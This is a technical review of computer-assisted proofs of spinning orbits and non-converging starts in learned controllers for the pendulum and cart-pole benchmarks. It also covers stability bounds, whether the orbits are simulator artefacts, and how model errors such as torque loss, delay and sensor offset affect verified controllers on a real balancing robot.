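According to the theorem, the reward at every step on these orbits is at most −0.198, so the return tends to minus infinity. This bound penalizes the formula's torque before clipping, whereas Gymnasium penalizes only the clipped torque. One of the orbits with h = 0.01 passes through θ ≈ 0.206 and ω ≈ 1.022, where the torque before clipping is about −7.23. Using the clipped torque reduces the penalty there from 0.052 to 0.004, so the reward is about −0.151. The return still tends to minus infinity, because the orbit never comes close to upright at rest.

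Theorem 3 proves orbits for the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9, under both rules with h = 0.025 and 0.0125, and under the semi-implicit rule with h = 0.05. The last of these is the native simulator, so this controller can fail even when the simulator isn't changed. The appendix lists five native orbits, on which one turn takes between 1.75 and 1.9 seconds. Theorem 4 proves orbits for the CMA-ES formula with k = 9 under explicit Euler, with h = 0.05 and 0.0125.

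The gradient-tuned formula can keep a rod spinning because its velocity term, −2.5ω cos θ, opposes the motion while the rod is above the horizontal and drives it while the rod is below. When the rod is spinning fast, the torque is at its limit most of the time. The motor then removes about 2π units of energy in the upper half of a turn and adds about as much in the lower half, so the rod can return to the top at the same speed. Full torque can stop an upright rod only if it is moving at less than about 1.56 radians per second. A faster rod continues into another turn. The published formula's velocity term, −3.12ω/cos θ, changes sign at the same angles.

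All ten of the study's own formulas have proved orbits under explicit Euler with h = 0.05 or a nearby step size. Only the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9 has proved orbits under the semi-implicit rule. For the large pendulum network, the search found no stable periodic orbit and no especially long persistent solution. The network's worst start in the native simulator gave a return of −426 over 1,000 steps.

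### Pendulums that hang for a while

The appendix also lists 142 persistent solutions for the pendulum formulas. Of these, 45 are in the native simulator, and 28 of those start with the rod within 0.1 radians and 0.1 radians per second of hanging at rest. All 28 later come within 0.01 of upright in both angle and speed, so they show a slow start more than a failure to balance.

The CMA-ES formula with k = 9, for example, gives zero torque when the rod hangs exactly at rest, so the rod stays there. In the native simulator, a small deviation from this state grows about fifteenfold per second, so starting ten times closer to it delays the swing-up by only about 0.8 seconds. Under Gymnasium's random starts, the chance that both the angle and the speed fall within 10⁻⁴ of this state is about three in a billion.

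One of the worst results in the study's main text has the same explanation. A formula with k = 9 has a return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps in the native simulator. This equals −1,000π² to the precision shown, the return of a rod that hangs motionless throughout.

Such cases are easy to produce under the definition of a persistent solution. A converging trajectory usually never reaches its limit exactly, so almost any start qualifies if ε is small enough. The appendix records when each solution first comes within 0.01 of upright, and 25 of the 45 native solutions do so in less than ten seconds, the length of a standard episode.

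Five of the native solutions are more serious. They belong to the two formulas with k = 7 and haven't come within 0.01 of upright after 50 seconds. The gradient-tuned one is

u = −(1.074ω cos θ + 3.064 sin θ) / 0.482.

At θ ≈ 2.730, about 23.6° from hanging, sin θ is 0.4. For a rod at rest there, the formula gives a torque of −2.54, which the simulator clips to −2. The acceleration is then 15 × 0.4 − 3 × 2 = 0, so the rod never moves. This is the second equilibrium that every continuous controller for this pendulum must have. If the rod moves slightly, the torque stays at its limit, so the velocity term has no effect. In the differential equation, the rod then swings around this angle forever, so a whole region of starting states, not just the equilibrium itself, never reaches upright.

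The study's example of a persistent solution that nearly settles after 17.8 seconds starts at the edge of such a region. It belongs to the other k = 7 formula, whose initial torque command is about −2.03, just beyond the limit, once the angle is shifted by one full turn to change its sign convention.

### Wobbling poles and runaway carts

On the cart-pole, the large network has the best mean return. In the native simulator, which uses explicit Euler with h = 0.01, it averages 383 out of a possible 500, while the small network averages 333 and the formula with k = 21 averages 334. With the semi-implicit rule, the large network still averages 381, but the small network falls to 273 and the formula to 220.

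The next table gives the largest penalty that the search found for each controller over 2,000 steps. A pole that stayed upright and at rest throughout would score −2,000.

| Controller | Explicit, h = 0.01 (native) | Semi-implicit, h = 0.01 | Explicit, h = 0.005 | Semi-implicit, h = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with k = 21 | 29,878 | 41,447 | 8,694 | 11,204 |
| Small network | 521 | 2,684,697 | 2,344 | 798,442 |
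| Large network | −227 | −307 | 1,182 | 396,075 |

The very large penalties come from speed. The small network's penalty of 2.68 million averages about 1,342 per step. If the cart's motion accounts for nearly all of this, the cart travels at about 52 metres per second, on a track 4.8 metres long. In every persistent solution that the appendix lists for the small network and the formulas, the cart leaves the track. An ordinary episode would end at that point, so most of the penalty comes from motion that would only be possible on an endless track.

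All three cart-pole formulas use only sin θ and θ', not the cart's position or velocity, so they can't respond when the cart drifts away. In one example with k = 21, the pole settles about 0.01 radians from upright while the cart keeps accelerating.

Theorem 5 states lower bounds on such penalties over 2,000 steps. For the formula with k = 21 and h = 0.01, the bounds are 2.66 × 10⁵ under the explicit rule and 3.77 × 10⁵ under the semi-implicit one. The appendix proves penalties of only up to 26,674 and 37,943, about a tenth of these values. The published version has the same exponents, so the error is probably in the theorem's statement. For the small network, the bounds are 6,263 under the explicit rule and 2.68 × 10⁶ under the semi-implicit one. The appendix lists 6,263 at h = 0.0025, but the largest proved penalty under the explicit rule at the native step size is 519. The theorem's qualitative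 point still holds, since solutions with large penalties exist.

Theorem 6 proves that periodic orbits exist for the large network under both Euler rules, with step sizes close to 0.01 and 0.005. The pole's largest tilt from upright is between 3.0° and 3.5°, depending on the orbit. The appendix prints the two smaller step sizes as 0.0004972 and 0.0004909, which must be a misprint by a factor of ten. With the corrected values, all four orbits have a period of about 0.7 seconds.

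The orbits stay at least ε = 0.036 from upright at rest, measured as the largest of |θ|, |θ'| and |x'| and ignoring the cart's position. The mean penalty is between −0.914 and −0.891 per step, compared with −1 for a motionless upright pole. The wobble barely lowers the ordinary reward, because cos θ stays above 0.998 and a 500-step episode loses less than one point.

The theorem disproves convergence for some starting states, but it doesn't show that the network drops the pole. An engineer might accept the wobble in a demonstration but not in a machine that has to hold still or run for years without wearing out its motor.

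The large network's more alarming result, the penalty of 396,075 at half the native step size, comes from an ordinary simulation because wrapping prevented a rigorous one.

### Does a larger controller fail less often?

Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness grows with the number of parameters, although they state the reverse in one sentence of their introduction. Their mean returns generally support the suggestion. Under explicit Euler on the pendulum, for example, the mean return is between −703 and −604 for the formulas, −304 for the small network and −138 for the large one.

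The evidence is still limited. The study compares one large network and one small network per task with a few formulas, and reports no repeated training runs for networks of the same size. The controllers also differ in more than size. The large networks learned by trial and error with TD3, whereas the others began as imitations, and the cart-pole formulas lack information about the cart that extra constants could not supply.

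Some of the results contradict the claim. With the semi-implicit rule and h = 0.005, the search found a cart-pole penalty for the large network 35 times the formula's. In the native simulator, the small network's mean penalty over 100 episodes is 404, slightly better than the large network's 426. For the pendulum formulas, raising k from 7 to 19 didn't eliminate orbits under explicit Euler. The worked controller, u = −2 tanh(4 sin θ + ω), has only three nonzero weights, yet the rod can't spin forever under it in continuous time, although the controller can't swing the rod up either.

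The data better support the narrower conclusion that the large networks in this study kept their average performance when the simulator changed, while most of the imitations didn't. Testing the effect of size would require training many networks of different sizes in the same way, with the same inputs, and running the same search on each.

### Bad starts that the search missed

The search can prove that a controller fails, but finding no failure is only weak evidence that the controller works. For example, the worst return the search found for the published formula in the native simulator was −874 over 1,000 steps. It missed a rest point about 1.4° from hanging, where the formula's torque of 0.12 exactly balances gravity. A rod that starts there at rest stays forever, and its return over 1,000 steps is about −9,720.

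The large pendulum network, like every continuous controller, has a rest point within 23.6° of hanging. An episode that starts there has a return of at most about −7,450 over 1,000 steps, far below the −426 that the search found, so the search missed the worst start. If this rest point repels nearby states, few starts are affected.

Many of the cart-pole solutions start very close to a corner of the same search box, with the pole 0.5 radians from hanging and moving at 0.5 radians per second. This suggests that there may be worse starts outside the box.

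*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) reports a similar negative result for a network trained with soft actor-critic on the Gymnasium pendulum. It concludes that the system has "no competing attractors". This conclusion doesn't rule out a second rest point that repels nearby states. The paper's formal guarantee covers only small changes to the starting state, so it can't exclude a distant attractor.

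A rigorous version of the cell graphs that Vieira and colleagues use could settle the question, because it would cover the whole state space.

### Could an adversary use these solutions?

Cyranka and colleagues call the persistent solutions "easily exploitable by an adversary" and claim to prove this for a wide class of controllers, but their theorems prove only that certain orbits and bad starting states exist. They don't define what an adversary may change, or by how much, and they don't carry out an attack.

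In their scenario, someone who knows the simulation setup reconfigures the system so that it tends towards a bad solution. Switching from one Euler rule to the other would do this for several formulas, but a person with that much access could also change the torque directly. A physical pendulum has no Euler rule to switch, although interfering with its controller's timing might have a comparable effect.

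Starting states close to hanging at rest would be of little use to an attacker, because they require very precise placement and usually delay the controller by only a few seconds. A spinning orbit is more useful if it attracts nearby states, because one push could then cause a permanent failure. For the published formula with h = 0.01, one state on the orbit is a lean of 11.8° with the rod moving away from upright at 1.02 radians per second, so an attacker wouldn't need an extreme disturbance to reach it. In the native simulator, the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9 is the only one known to have such an orbit.

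The claim has much less support for the large networks. The pendulum network has no known stable orbit, and the proved cart-pole orbits keep the pole within a few degrees of upright. An attacker might exploit the runaway cart at half the step size, but the study has no proof for that case and doesn't test how easily a disturbance could cause it.

Other research gives better evidence that attacks on learned controllers are possible. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trains an adversary to choose a sequence of disturbances while a four-legged robot walks. A controller trained under randomised conditions could withstand larger pushes but still failed under the learned attacks. Further training against the attacks made the controller more robust, including on a real robot. These attacks rely on well-timed disturbances and don't need a periodic orbit, so they support the general concern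 about adversaries but don't show that the pendulum and cart-pole solutions are easy to exploit.

### Related proofs since 2023

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated these proofs or directly extended them to other controllers. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (2025), a related work, develops the method in other settings. It proves that stable and unstable orbits with periods from 2 to 80 exist in two models from mathematical biology, the logistic map and a predator-prey system.

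*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies controllers with memory. In simulations, their internal states settle into closed loops after training, and the loops persist from one episode to the next. The paper treats these loops as a normal result of successful learning, so a periodic orbit isn't always a sign of failure. Its evidence is numerical, so it doesn't prove that the loops close exactly.

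*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) is the closest match in method, though it has no physical plant. It studies a map with 896 variables built from a complete transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and proves that three periodic orbits exist. One of them repeats after eight steps. The proof for this orbit treats every state on it as an unknown, as Cyranka and colleagues do, which gives 7,168 unknowns. The paper also proves that this orbit attracts nearby states, by bounding powers of the map's derivative over one full period. Cyranka and colleagues instead infer that their orbits are stable from the fact that the search found them.

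## Whether a proved orbit attracts and survives a change of model

The existence theorem proves that exactly one orbit lies within a small distance of the computed states, but it doesn't determine whether nearby trajectories approach that orbit or move away from it. A rod almost never starts exactly on an orbit, so a whole region of starts leads to endless spinning if the orbit attracts, while most nearby starts end up elsewhere if it repels.

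### What the search shows about stability

Cyranka and colleagues say that all their proved orbits must be stable, and therefore visible in simulations, because they found the orbits by simulation. They mean Lyapunov stability, which requires trajectories that start near the orbit to stay near it, but not to converge to it.

But a simulation can also follow an unstable orbit for a long time. Suppose a 27-step orbit has a multiplier of 1.1, so a small deviation grows by 10% per turn. In 1,000 steps the rod makes about 37 turns, and the deviation grows about 34-fold. A simulation that starts within 10⁻⁴ of the orbit would still be within about 0.004 of it at the end of the search.

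One such case is the study's example of a persistent solution that nearly settles after 17.8 seconds. It follows what the paper describes as an unstable periodic orbit before converging to upright. The search ranked this start highly because it evaluated only the first 12.5 seconds.

The proved orbit may also differ from the one the simulation followed, because the Newton correction converges to unstable orbits as readily as to stable ones.

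If the controller is continuous, at most half of the pendulum's orbits that make exactly one turn in a given direction in m steps can attract, provided that none has a multiplier of 1. To see this, count each state on these orbits as +1 or −1, the sign of (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are its multipliers. The simulator clips the speed, so it maps the cylinder of states with |ω| ≤ 8 continuously into itself. By a standard theorem, the total then stays the same if we continuously slow the simulator down until nothing moves. A motionless rod makes no turns, so the total is zero and half of the orbits count as −1. Those orbits can't attract, because the states on an attracting orbit count as +1.

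The study's tables may include both attracting and non-attracting orbits. For the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9, they list two 38-step orbits that turn in the same direction in the native simulator. One may be the non-attracting partner of the other, but the study doesn't report their multipliers.

Direct simulation gives better evidence of attraction. For the published formula, Cyranka and colleagues simulated 100 rods that started at rest at random angles. In two modified simulators, some of them settled into spinning. This is good numerical evidence, but not proof, that a spin attracts.

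### Bounding the multipliers

To prove that an orbit attracts, one multiplies the derivatives of the closed-loop map around it:

D = Dg(xₘ₋₁) ⋯ Dg(x₁) Dg(x₀).

The existence proof already encloses every state, so interval arithmetic can enclose each factor and then the product. For the pendulum, D is a 2 × 2 matrix, and both its eigenvalues, the orbit's multipliers, lie inside the unit circle exactly when

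det D < 1 and |trace D| < 1 + det D.

In the two-step example, g(x) = −2 tanh x has slope −0.16637 at both states, to five decimals. The multiplier is the product of the two slopes, about 0.028. A small deviation therefore shrinks to less than 3% of its size every two steps.

This proves only that starts in some neighbourhood converge. To find a specific neighbourhood, we bound the slope over a larger interval. Within 0.9 of either state, the slope never exceeds 0.83 in absolute value. Each step therefore reduces the distance to the corresponding orbit state by at least 17%, and every start in these two intervals converges to the orbit. With several state variables, the same argument requires a norm in which the derivative of m steps stays below 1 throughout a ball. Such a norm exists whenever all the multipliers lie inside the unit circle. The ball must also avoid the corners that clipping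 creates.

A product of 1,870 matrices can suffer badly from wrapping. One can avoid this in the same way as for the orbit, by treating intermediate results as unknowns. The equations are

vᵢ₊₁ = Dg(xᵢ)vᵢ, with Dg(xₘ₋₁)vₘ₋₁ = λv₀,

where λ is a multiplier and the vectors vᵢ follow a small deviation around the orbit. A contraction proof then encloses λ without forming the long product.

### Stability proofs for other systems

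Researchers have already used interval methods to prove both stability and instability for a pendulum in continuous time. Earlier work used them to prove chaos in a driven pendulum with friction. In *On the existence and stabilization of an upper unstable limit cycle*, Bánhelyi, Csendes and Hatvani prove that the same pendulum has a periodic motion near the top that repeats every 2π units of time, the period of the force. One multiplier of this motion is about 321.8, so a small deviation grows more than 300-fold in one period.

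They then stabilise this motion by shaking the pivot four times per period, along the direction the rod points during the unstable motion. With the shaking, the multipliers are about −0.414 ± 0.60i. Their absolute value is about 0.73, so small deviations eventually shrink by about 27% per period on average. The shaking follows a stored timetable and doesn't respond to the rod's state, so this controller is much easier to analyse than a trained network.

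*Rigorous Verification of Period-Doubling Bifurcations in Maps* (Hénot and Lessard, 2026) proves that an attracting two-step orbit appears when a fixed point loses stability. For example, the map −a tanh x has slope −a at zero, so its fixed point there becomes unstable when a passes 1. The theorem's coefficient c is −2/3 for this map, and because c is negative, an attracting two-step orbit exists for a slightly above 1. The theorem gives no range for a, so the case a = 2 needs the separate calculation above.

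Their main example is a population model with ten variables. To bound its eigenvalues, they change to coordinates in which the derivative matrix is almost diagonal. Each eigenvalue then lies in a small disc around a diagonal entry. One eigenvalue is exactly −1 at the transition, and the other nine lie within 0.337 of zero.

In *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators*, Church, Dai and colleagues (2025) prove stability for a whole family of orbits in a continuous-time model of two predators and one prey. For every carrying capacity between about 93.05 and 126.31, the model has a stable periodic orbit with all three species present. They first prove that the family exists, then use a similar contraction argument to prove stability. Church and Lessard also co-wrote the 2023 study of neural controllers, so the specialists who worked on its existence proofs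 now have methods for proving stability too.

### Small changes to the map

An orbit of a map survives every sufficiently small smooth change if none of its multipliers equals 1. In that case, the derivative of the system of equations for the orbit is invertible, and the implicit function theorem gives a nearby solution for the changed map. The existence theorem already proves that this derivative is invertible, so all orbits proved at a fixed step size survive small enough changes in gravity, the controller's constants or the step size. An attracting orbit still attracts after a small enough change, because the multipliers vary continuously.

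The bounds from the existence proof also give a range of model changes for which the proof still holds. In the two-step example, replacing the factor 2 with *a* adds at most 1.15|*a* − 2| to Y and 0.11|*a* − 2| to Z₀ + Z₂. With r* = 0.01, the conditions still hold for every *a* between 1.992 and 2.008. Cyranka and colleagues don't compute such ranges for their controllers. Switching from one Euler rule to the other at h = 0.05 may be too large a change.

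### Closed curves in the simulator

In continuous time, the multiplier of 1 reflects only a shift along the orbit, so it doesn't affect whether the orbit attracts. *Convergence of numerical ODE solvers and Lyapunov's theory of stability* defines the orbit's multipliers using only deviations across it. One places a small surface across the orbit, follows nearby trajectories until they return to it, and takes the eigenvalues of the return map's derivative. For the pendulum, this leaves a single multiplier. In the driven pendulum, however, the force depends on time, so a shift along the orbit puts the rod out of step with the force.

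If none of the remaining multipliers has absolute value 1, the simulator has an invariant closed curve near the orbit for all sufficiently small step sizes h. *On invariant closed curves for one-step methods* proves this for smooth equations, and also proves that the curve attracts if the orbit does. For Euler's rule, the distance between the curve and the orbit shrinks in proportion to h.

Whether the states on the curve repeat depends on the rotation number, the average fraction of a circuit that a state completes per step. *The Period adding and incrementing bifurcations* (2014) states the standard result that a continuous map of a circle has a periodic orbit if this number is rational. If it is irrational, no state on the curve returns exactly to its starting point.

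Fečkan and Kelemen (2013), in *Discretization of Poincaré map*, distinguish two closed curves near an orbit of a differential equation. One is the invariant curve at a fixed step size. The other consists of states that return exactly after m steps, where the step size varies from state to state but stays close to the period divided by m. A proof that treats the step size as an unknown finds one point on the second curve, and the choice of starting angle determines which point.

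The pendulum's native step size appears too large for this simple picture. For the gradient-tuned formula, Cyranka and colleagues prove clockwise orbits with 35, 37 and 38 steps, all at exactly h = 0.05. All orbits on a single curve that the simulator maps one-to-one onto itself have the same rotation number, so these three orbits, with rotation numbers 1/35, 1/37 and 1/38, can't share such a curve.

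### Are the spinning orbits artefacts of the simulator?

All these theorems assume an orbit of the differential equation and draw a conclusion about the simulator. The published proofs start from orbits of the simulator, so they would need theorems that go the other way. An orbit of the simulator could exist only because of the integration rule, as Rychlik's four-step cycle does under Heun's method.

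One can test this by comparing how long the orbits last. The next table gives the number of steps for the published formula, taken from the study's appendix, and that number multiplied by h. The study lists no semi-implicit orbit for the two largest step sizes.

| Step size | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 steps, 1.40 s | – |
| 0.025 | 55 steps, 1.375 s | – |
| 0.01 | 166 steps, 1.66 s | 202 steps, 2.02 s |
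| 0.005 | 358 steps, 1.79 s | 398 steps, 1.99 s |
| 0.0025 | 721 steps, 1.80 s | 760 steps, 1.90 s |
| 0.001 | 1,839 steps, 1.84 s | 1,870 steps, 1.87 s |

The gap between the two rules falls from 0.36 to 0.03 seconds, roughly in proportion to h, as expected if both approximate the same motion. Extrapolating linearly to h = 0 from the last two values in each column gives 1.863 and 1.850 seconds. This suggests that the differential equation has a rotation lasting about 1.86 seconds.

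No test of this formula in the native simulator showed spinning, possibly because the rod only just gets over the top. From the state listed for semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.001, the rod slows to about 0.85 radians per second at 23.6° past upright. There ω²/6 is about 0.12, compared with 10.7 near the bottom, so a fairly small integration error could stop the spin. With h = 0.01, the lowest speed is only about 0.7 radians per second.

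The agreement in the table is still not a proof. Each theorem covers a single step size, and none bounds the distance to a solution of the differential equation. Theorems about smooth equations don't apply either, because the torque in the published formula jumps when the rod passes the horizontal. *Periodic Orbits of Planar Discontinuous System Under Discretization* (Dieci, Eirola and Elia, 2018) studies a simpler system with such a jump. Its trajectories under Euler's rule stay in a band around the periodic orbit, but there is generally no closed curve that they follow. The width of the band shrinks in proportion to the step size. A periodic orbit reappears if the simulator lands exactly on the line where the jump occurs each time it crosses.

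An energy argument does prove that the published formula can keep the rod spinning forever in continuous time. Suppose the simulator's torque limit applies but its speed limit doesn't, and let the rod pass the horizontal on its way up at 7.2 radians per second or more. With E = ω²/6 + 5 cos θ, a counterclockwise turn through a small angle dθ changes the energy by u dθ. The torque is never below −2, so in the upper half of the turn

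ω²/6 ≥ 8.64 − 2(θ + π/2) − 5 cos θ.

The right-hand side is smallest at 23.6° past upright, where it is about 0.09. The rod therefore gets over the top and loses at most 2π units of energy on the way. In the lower half, the formula gives a torque well above 2 at these speeds, so the motor delivers exactly 2 and adds 2π units. The rod returns to the horizontal at least as fast as before, and the same argument applies to every later turn.

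If the rod passes the horizontal at 8 radians per second or more, the motor also brakes at full torque throughout the upper half. The energy gained then exactly equals the energy lost, so every such spin is periodic. These spins form a continuous family, one for each speed, and none attracts its neighbours.

The simulator limits speed to 8 radians per second, and spins that reach this limit all leave it in the same state, 23.6° past the hanging position, so any earlier difference in speed disappears. They then pass the horizontal at about 7.10 radians per second, slightly below 7.16, the minimum for the energy argument to apply. According to a numerical calculation, the rod still gets over the top because the formula briefly brakes at less than full torque. The endless spinning is therefore not an artefact of Euler's rule, but the single attracting orbit near 1.86 seconds seems to depend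 on the speed limit.

The evidence is weaker for the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9. At h = 0.0125, its orbits still differ considerably between the two rules, lasting about 1.48 seconds under explicit Euler and 1.75 under semi-implicit Euler. This formula has no jump, which makes a proof in continuous time more practical. *Proving the existence of numerically detected planar limit cycles* (2016) draws a closed curve on each side of a simulated cycle and proves that trajectories cross both curves into the strip between them, or cross both out of it. If the strip contains no rest point, it must contain a periodic orbit. *Proving the Convergence to Limit Cycles using Periodically Decreasing Jacobian Matrix Measures* (2023) instead bounds the rate at which the distance between neighbouring trajectories changes across the cycle. If this bound, totalled over one period, is sufficiently negative,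 the method proves that a limit cycle exists and gives an invariant zone around it.

The strip method works only with two state variables, so it can't settle the question for the cart-pole. The large network's wobble has nearly the same period under both rules and at both step sizes, which suggests that it also exists in continuous time. To prove this, a validated integrator would have to enclose the wobble over one full period in all the variables that affect it.

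## What the proofs leave unverified about the real machine

A continuous-time proof would no longer depend on a simulator's step size, but it would still be about equations. Before applying it to a real pendulum, an engineer needs evidence that the equations describe the machine and that the sensors report its state accurately. The controller's computer and the verifier also have to do their arithmetic correctly.

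### A proof and a robot

In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) formally verified the stability of a neural controller and ran it on a physical robot. The robot, Sigi, is 14 cm tall and balances on two wheels. Like the cart-pole, it has four state variables: its position and velocity along the floor, the body's angle from upright (the pitch) and the pitch rate. A small onboard computer updates the motor voltage every 0.01 seconds.

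The model treats the robot as two rigid bodies, with a frictionless joint and wheels that never slip. It leaves out backlash, the free play between gear teeth. To measure the motor constants, the researchers turned the robot upside down and let the wheels spin freely. They then clamped the wheels to estimate the body's moment of inertia and the height of its centre of gravity. They linearised the equations at the upright position and converted them to a discrete-time model in which the voltage stays constant during each step.

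No sensor on the robot measures the pitch directly. A gyroscope follows fast changes but drifts, while an accelerometer shows the direction of gravity but also responds to the robot's own acceleration. The estimator combines the two and uses wheel sensors for position and velocity. A filter on the wheel signal reduces the effect of backlash but delays slow changes by about 0.02 seconds, or two control steps. The battery pack moves the centre of gravity slightly to one side, so the estimated pitch was off by about 0.078 radians, or 4.5°. The researchers measured this offset and subtracted it by hand.

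The network imitates a model predictive controller, which plans the next 0.3 seconds at every step by solving an optimisation problem and applies only the first voltage of the plan. The controller is tube-based, meaning a second feedback law keeps the robot within a small ellipsoid around the plan despite disturbances of up to 0.075 volts. This allowance leaves room for imitation errors. The predictive controller is too slow for the robot's computer, so the researchers ran it offline at about 2.3 million states and trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 18, 12 and 6 neurons on its outputs. They then adjusted the last layer so that the network outputs exactly zero volts when the robot is upright, and added two neurons that clip the output at ±2 volts.

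The stability proof uses sum-of-squares programming. For each ReLU neuron with input z and output y, the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 describe the neuron exactly. One optimisation problem finds a function V that decreases at every step inside a chosen ellipsoid of states, and a second finds the largest sublevel set of V within that ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's published matrix implies that the certified region is limited to pitch angles within about 0.12 radians (7°). The paper omits V because it has too many terms to print, and it doesn't report checking the solver's rounded numbers in exact arithmetic.

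The researchers trained this network before they looked for a certificate. This partly answers the objection that such proofs work only for controllers chosen to suit the proof, although the paper reports the result for only one network.

Each hardware test run began with 60 seconds of sensor calibration. The robot then spent 40 seconds either standing still or moving to a new position. The table compares the network with LQR, using five runs of each task for each controller. Typical errors are root-mean-square values averaged over the five runs.

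| Error | Standing, LQR | Standing, network | Moving, LQR | Moving, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical position error | 2.79 cm | 1.68 cm | 4.02 cm | 2.48 cm |
| Largest position error | 8.50 cm | 4.56 cm | 13.8 cm | 8.40 cm |
| Typical pitch error | 0.017 rad | 0.024 rad | 0.018 rad | 0.026 rad |
| Largest pitch error | 0.088 rad | 0.085 rad | 0.070 rad | 0.326 rad |

The network kept the robot closer to its target position, but the pitch varied more. The largest pitch error, 0.326 radians, was far outside the certified region and outside the training data, which ended at 0.218. The paper reports no falls, but the proof doesn't cover the robot's recovery from that state.

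The proof covers the network, including the clipping, in a loop with the linearised model. It assumes that the network receives the exact state and that its output takes effect immediately. It doesn't cover the estimator, the backlash or the rounding in the robot's computer. It also leaves out three signals that the software adds to the network's output: a planned voltage for moving, a steering correction and compensation for the dead band, the range of voltages too low to turn the motors. The researchers measured the dead band as 0.625 volts, give or take 0.1. That uncertainty alone exceeds the 0.075 volts that the predictive controller can tolerate.

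Linearisation is probably a smaller source of error, since sin θ differs from θ by only about 0.2% at the edge of the certified region. Detailleur and colleagues attribute part of the robot's constraint violations to backlash.

### Torque, weight and friction

The worked controller shows how large such errors can become before a theorem fails. Suppose the motor delivers only a fraction k of the torque in the model:

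θ'' = 15 sin θ − 6k tanh(4 sin θ + ω).

Near upright this becomes θ'' ≈ −(24k − 15)θ − 6kω, which is stable only if k is greater than 0.625, so a torque loss of 37.5% removes linear stability. A rod 60% heavier has the same effect, because the acceleration the motor produces is inversely proportional to the rod's mass, while the acceleration from gravity doesn't depend on mass.

As torque falls, the region of attraction shrinks before stability disappears. With full torque, the neighbouring rest points are about ±20.9° from upright. With 20% less torque, they are at about ±13.6°, so a rod that starts at rest at 15° no longer recovers.

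The certificate fails at an even smaller loss. With a 20% loss, V increases at θ = 0.15 and ω = 0.3, a state inside the certified set V ≤ 0.04. The old proof therefore no longer applies, although this doesn't prove that the rod falls from there. With a 27% loss, the rest points lie inside the set, so the theorem's conclusion is false for that machine.

A proof can cover uncertain torque by treating k as an interval. The inequalities from the balancing proof show that V ≤ 0.03 is a region of attraction for every k between 0.95 and 1. The result holds even if k varies within this range over time, because the same V works for every value. A verifier can also add k to its boxes as another variable, which makes three variables for the pendulum and five for the cart-pole.

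Dry friction can stop the rod from converging to upright even when the controller works well. If friction in the pivot can resist a torque of 0.05, the rod can stick anywhere within about 0.95° of upright. Friction proportional to speed adds damping, which helps near the top. A rod that bends adds at least two state variables, the size of the bend and its rate of change, so a proof for a flexible pendulum must cover at least four, as many as a rigid cart-pole has.

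### Late and held torques

The worked controller's torque responds immediately to the state. A real one needs time to read sensors, run the network and change the motor current. With a total delay of d seconds, the linearised loop is

θ''(t) = 15θ(t) − 24θ(t − d) − 6ω(t − d).

As d grows, the loop first loses stability when it can sustain an oscillation of constant size. Substituting θ = e^(iνt) gives

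(24 + 6iν)e^(−iνd) = ν² + 15.

The two sides must have equal magnitudes, so 576 + 36ν² = (ν² + 15)², which gives ν ≈ 4.69. The left-hand side must also be real and positive, so νd = arctan(ν/4). The loop therefore tolerates a delay of up to about 0.184 seconds.

Holding the torque constant between updates has a similar effect. If the controller updates every h seconds and there is no other delay, an exact calculation for the linearised loop gives the limit tanh(√15 h/2) < √15/(6k), or about 0.40 seconds at full torque. A held torque is on average half an interval old, so this limit is close to twice the tolerated delay.

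The table combines these limits with errors in the torque.

| Torque compared with the model | Neighbouring rest points | Longest delay | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±13.6° | 0.21 s | 0.58 s |
| 100% | ±20.9° | 0.18 s | 0.40 s |
| 120% | ±27.1° | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |

A stronger motor recovers from larger leans but tolerates less delay. Checking one source of error at a time, with everything else at its modelled value, can therefore miss a combination of errors that makes the controller fail.

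Motor dynamics add another lag. If the torque approaches its commanded value with a time constant T, the linearised loop has the characteristic equation

Ts³ + s² + (6 − 15T)s + 9 = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check that every root has a negative real part, gives the limit T < 0.25 seconds. Like the limits in the table, this one applies only to very small deviations from upright. The region of attraction may shrink greatly well before T reaches 0.25 seconds.

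A Lyapunov proof that accounts for delay must include in the state any commands that have not yet taken effect. If the controller updates every 0.05 seconds and each command takes effect three updates late, the pendulum's state grows from two variables to five. If the update interval varies, the proof must cover every interval that can occur.

The result can depend on how time is modeled. In the ARCH competition, the single-pendulum network passed when the torque was held constant between control updates but failed when the feedback was continuous.

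### A wrong angle

If the sensor adds a constant error b to the angle, the worked controller balances away from upright. Near upright, the rest condition is 15θ = 24(θ + b), so θ = −8b/3. An error of 1° moves the rest point by about 2.7° in the opposite direction.

Solving the full equation shows that the pendulum has no rest point near upright once b exceeds about 0.068 radians (3.9°). The offset on Sigi was 0.078 radians. If an error of that size were left uncorrected, the worked controller could not balance the rod at all, even though the certificate for the exact angle would still be valid.

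The robot's accelerometer can also cause temporary errors in the estimated pitch, because the estimator neglects forward acceleration. A steady forward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared tilts the apparent direction of gravity by about 0.10 radians. The accelerometer affects the estimate only over about two seconds, so short bursts of acceleration cause little error.

A complete proof would include the state estimator's variables and a bound on the sensor noise. The angle-only pendulum certificate by Yang and colleagues includes an estimator but assumes exact angle measurements. With persistent noise, the system usually can't converge to an exact point, so the proof would have to make a weaker claim.

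### How a margin absorbs model error

A proof that V decreases with room to spare can still give a useful result when the model is slightly wrong. Let r be the distance from upright and suppose that, on a sublevel set V ≤ c, the model satisfies

V' ≤ −ar² and ‖∇V‖ ≤ br.

If the real system obeys x' = f(x) + d(x, t), where the error d never exceeds D, then

V' ≤ −ar² + bDr.

This is negative whenever r > bD/a. Let m be the largest value of V within distance bD/a of upright. If m is below c, every trajectory that starts in V ≤ c enters each sublevel set slightly larger than V ≤ m and stays there, so the state converges to a small set instead of a point.

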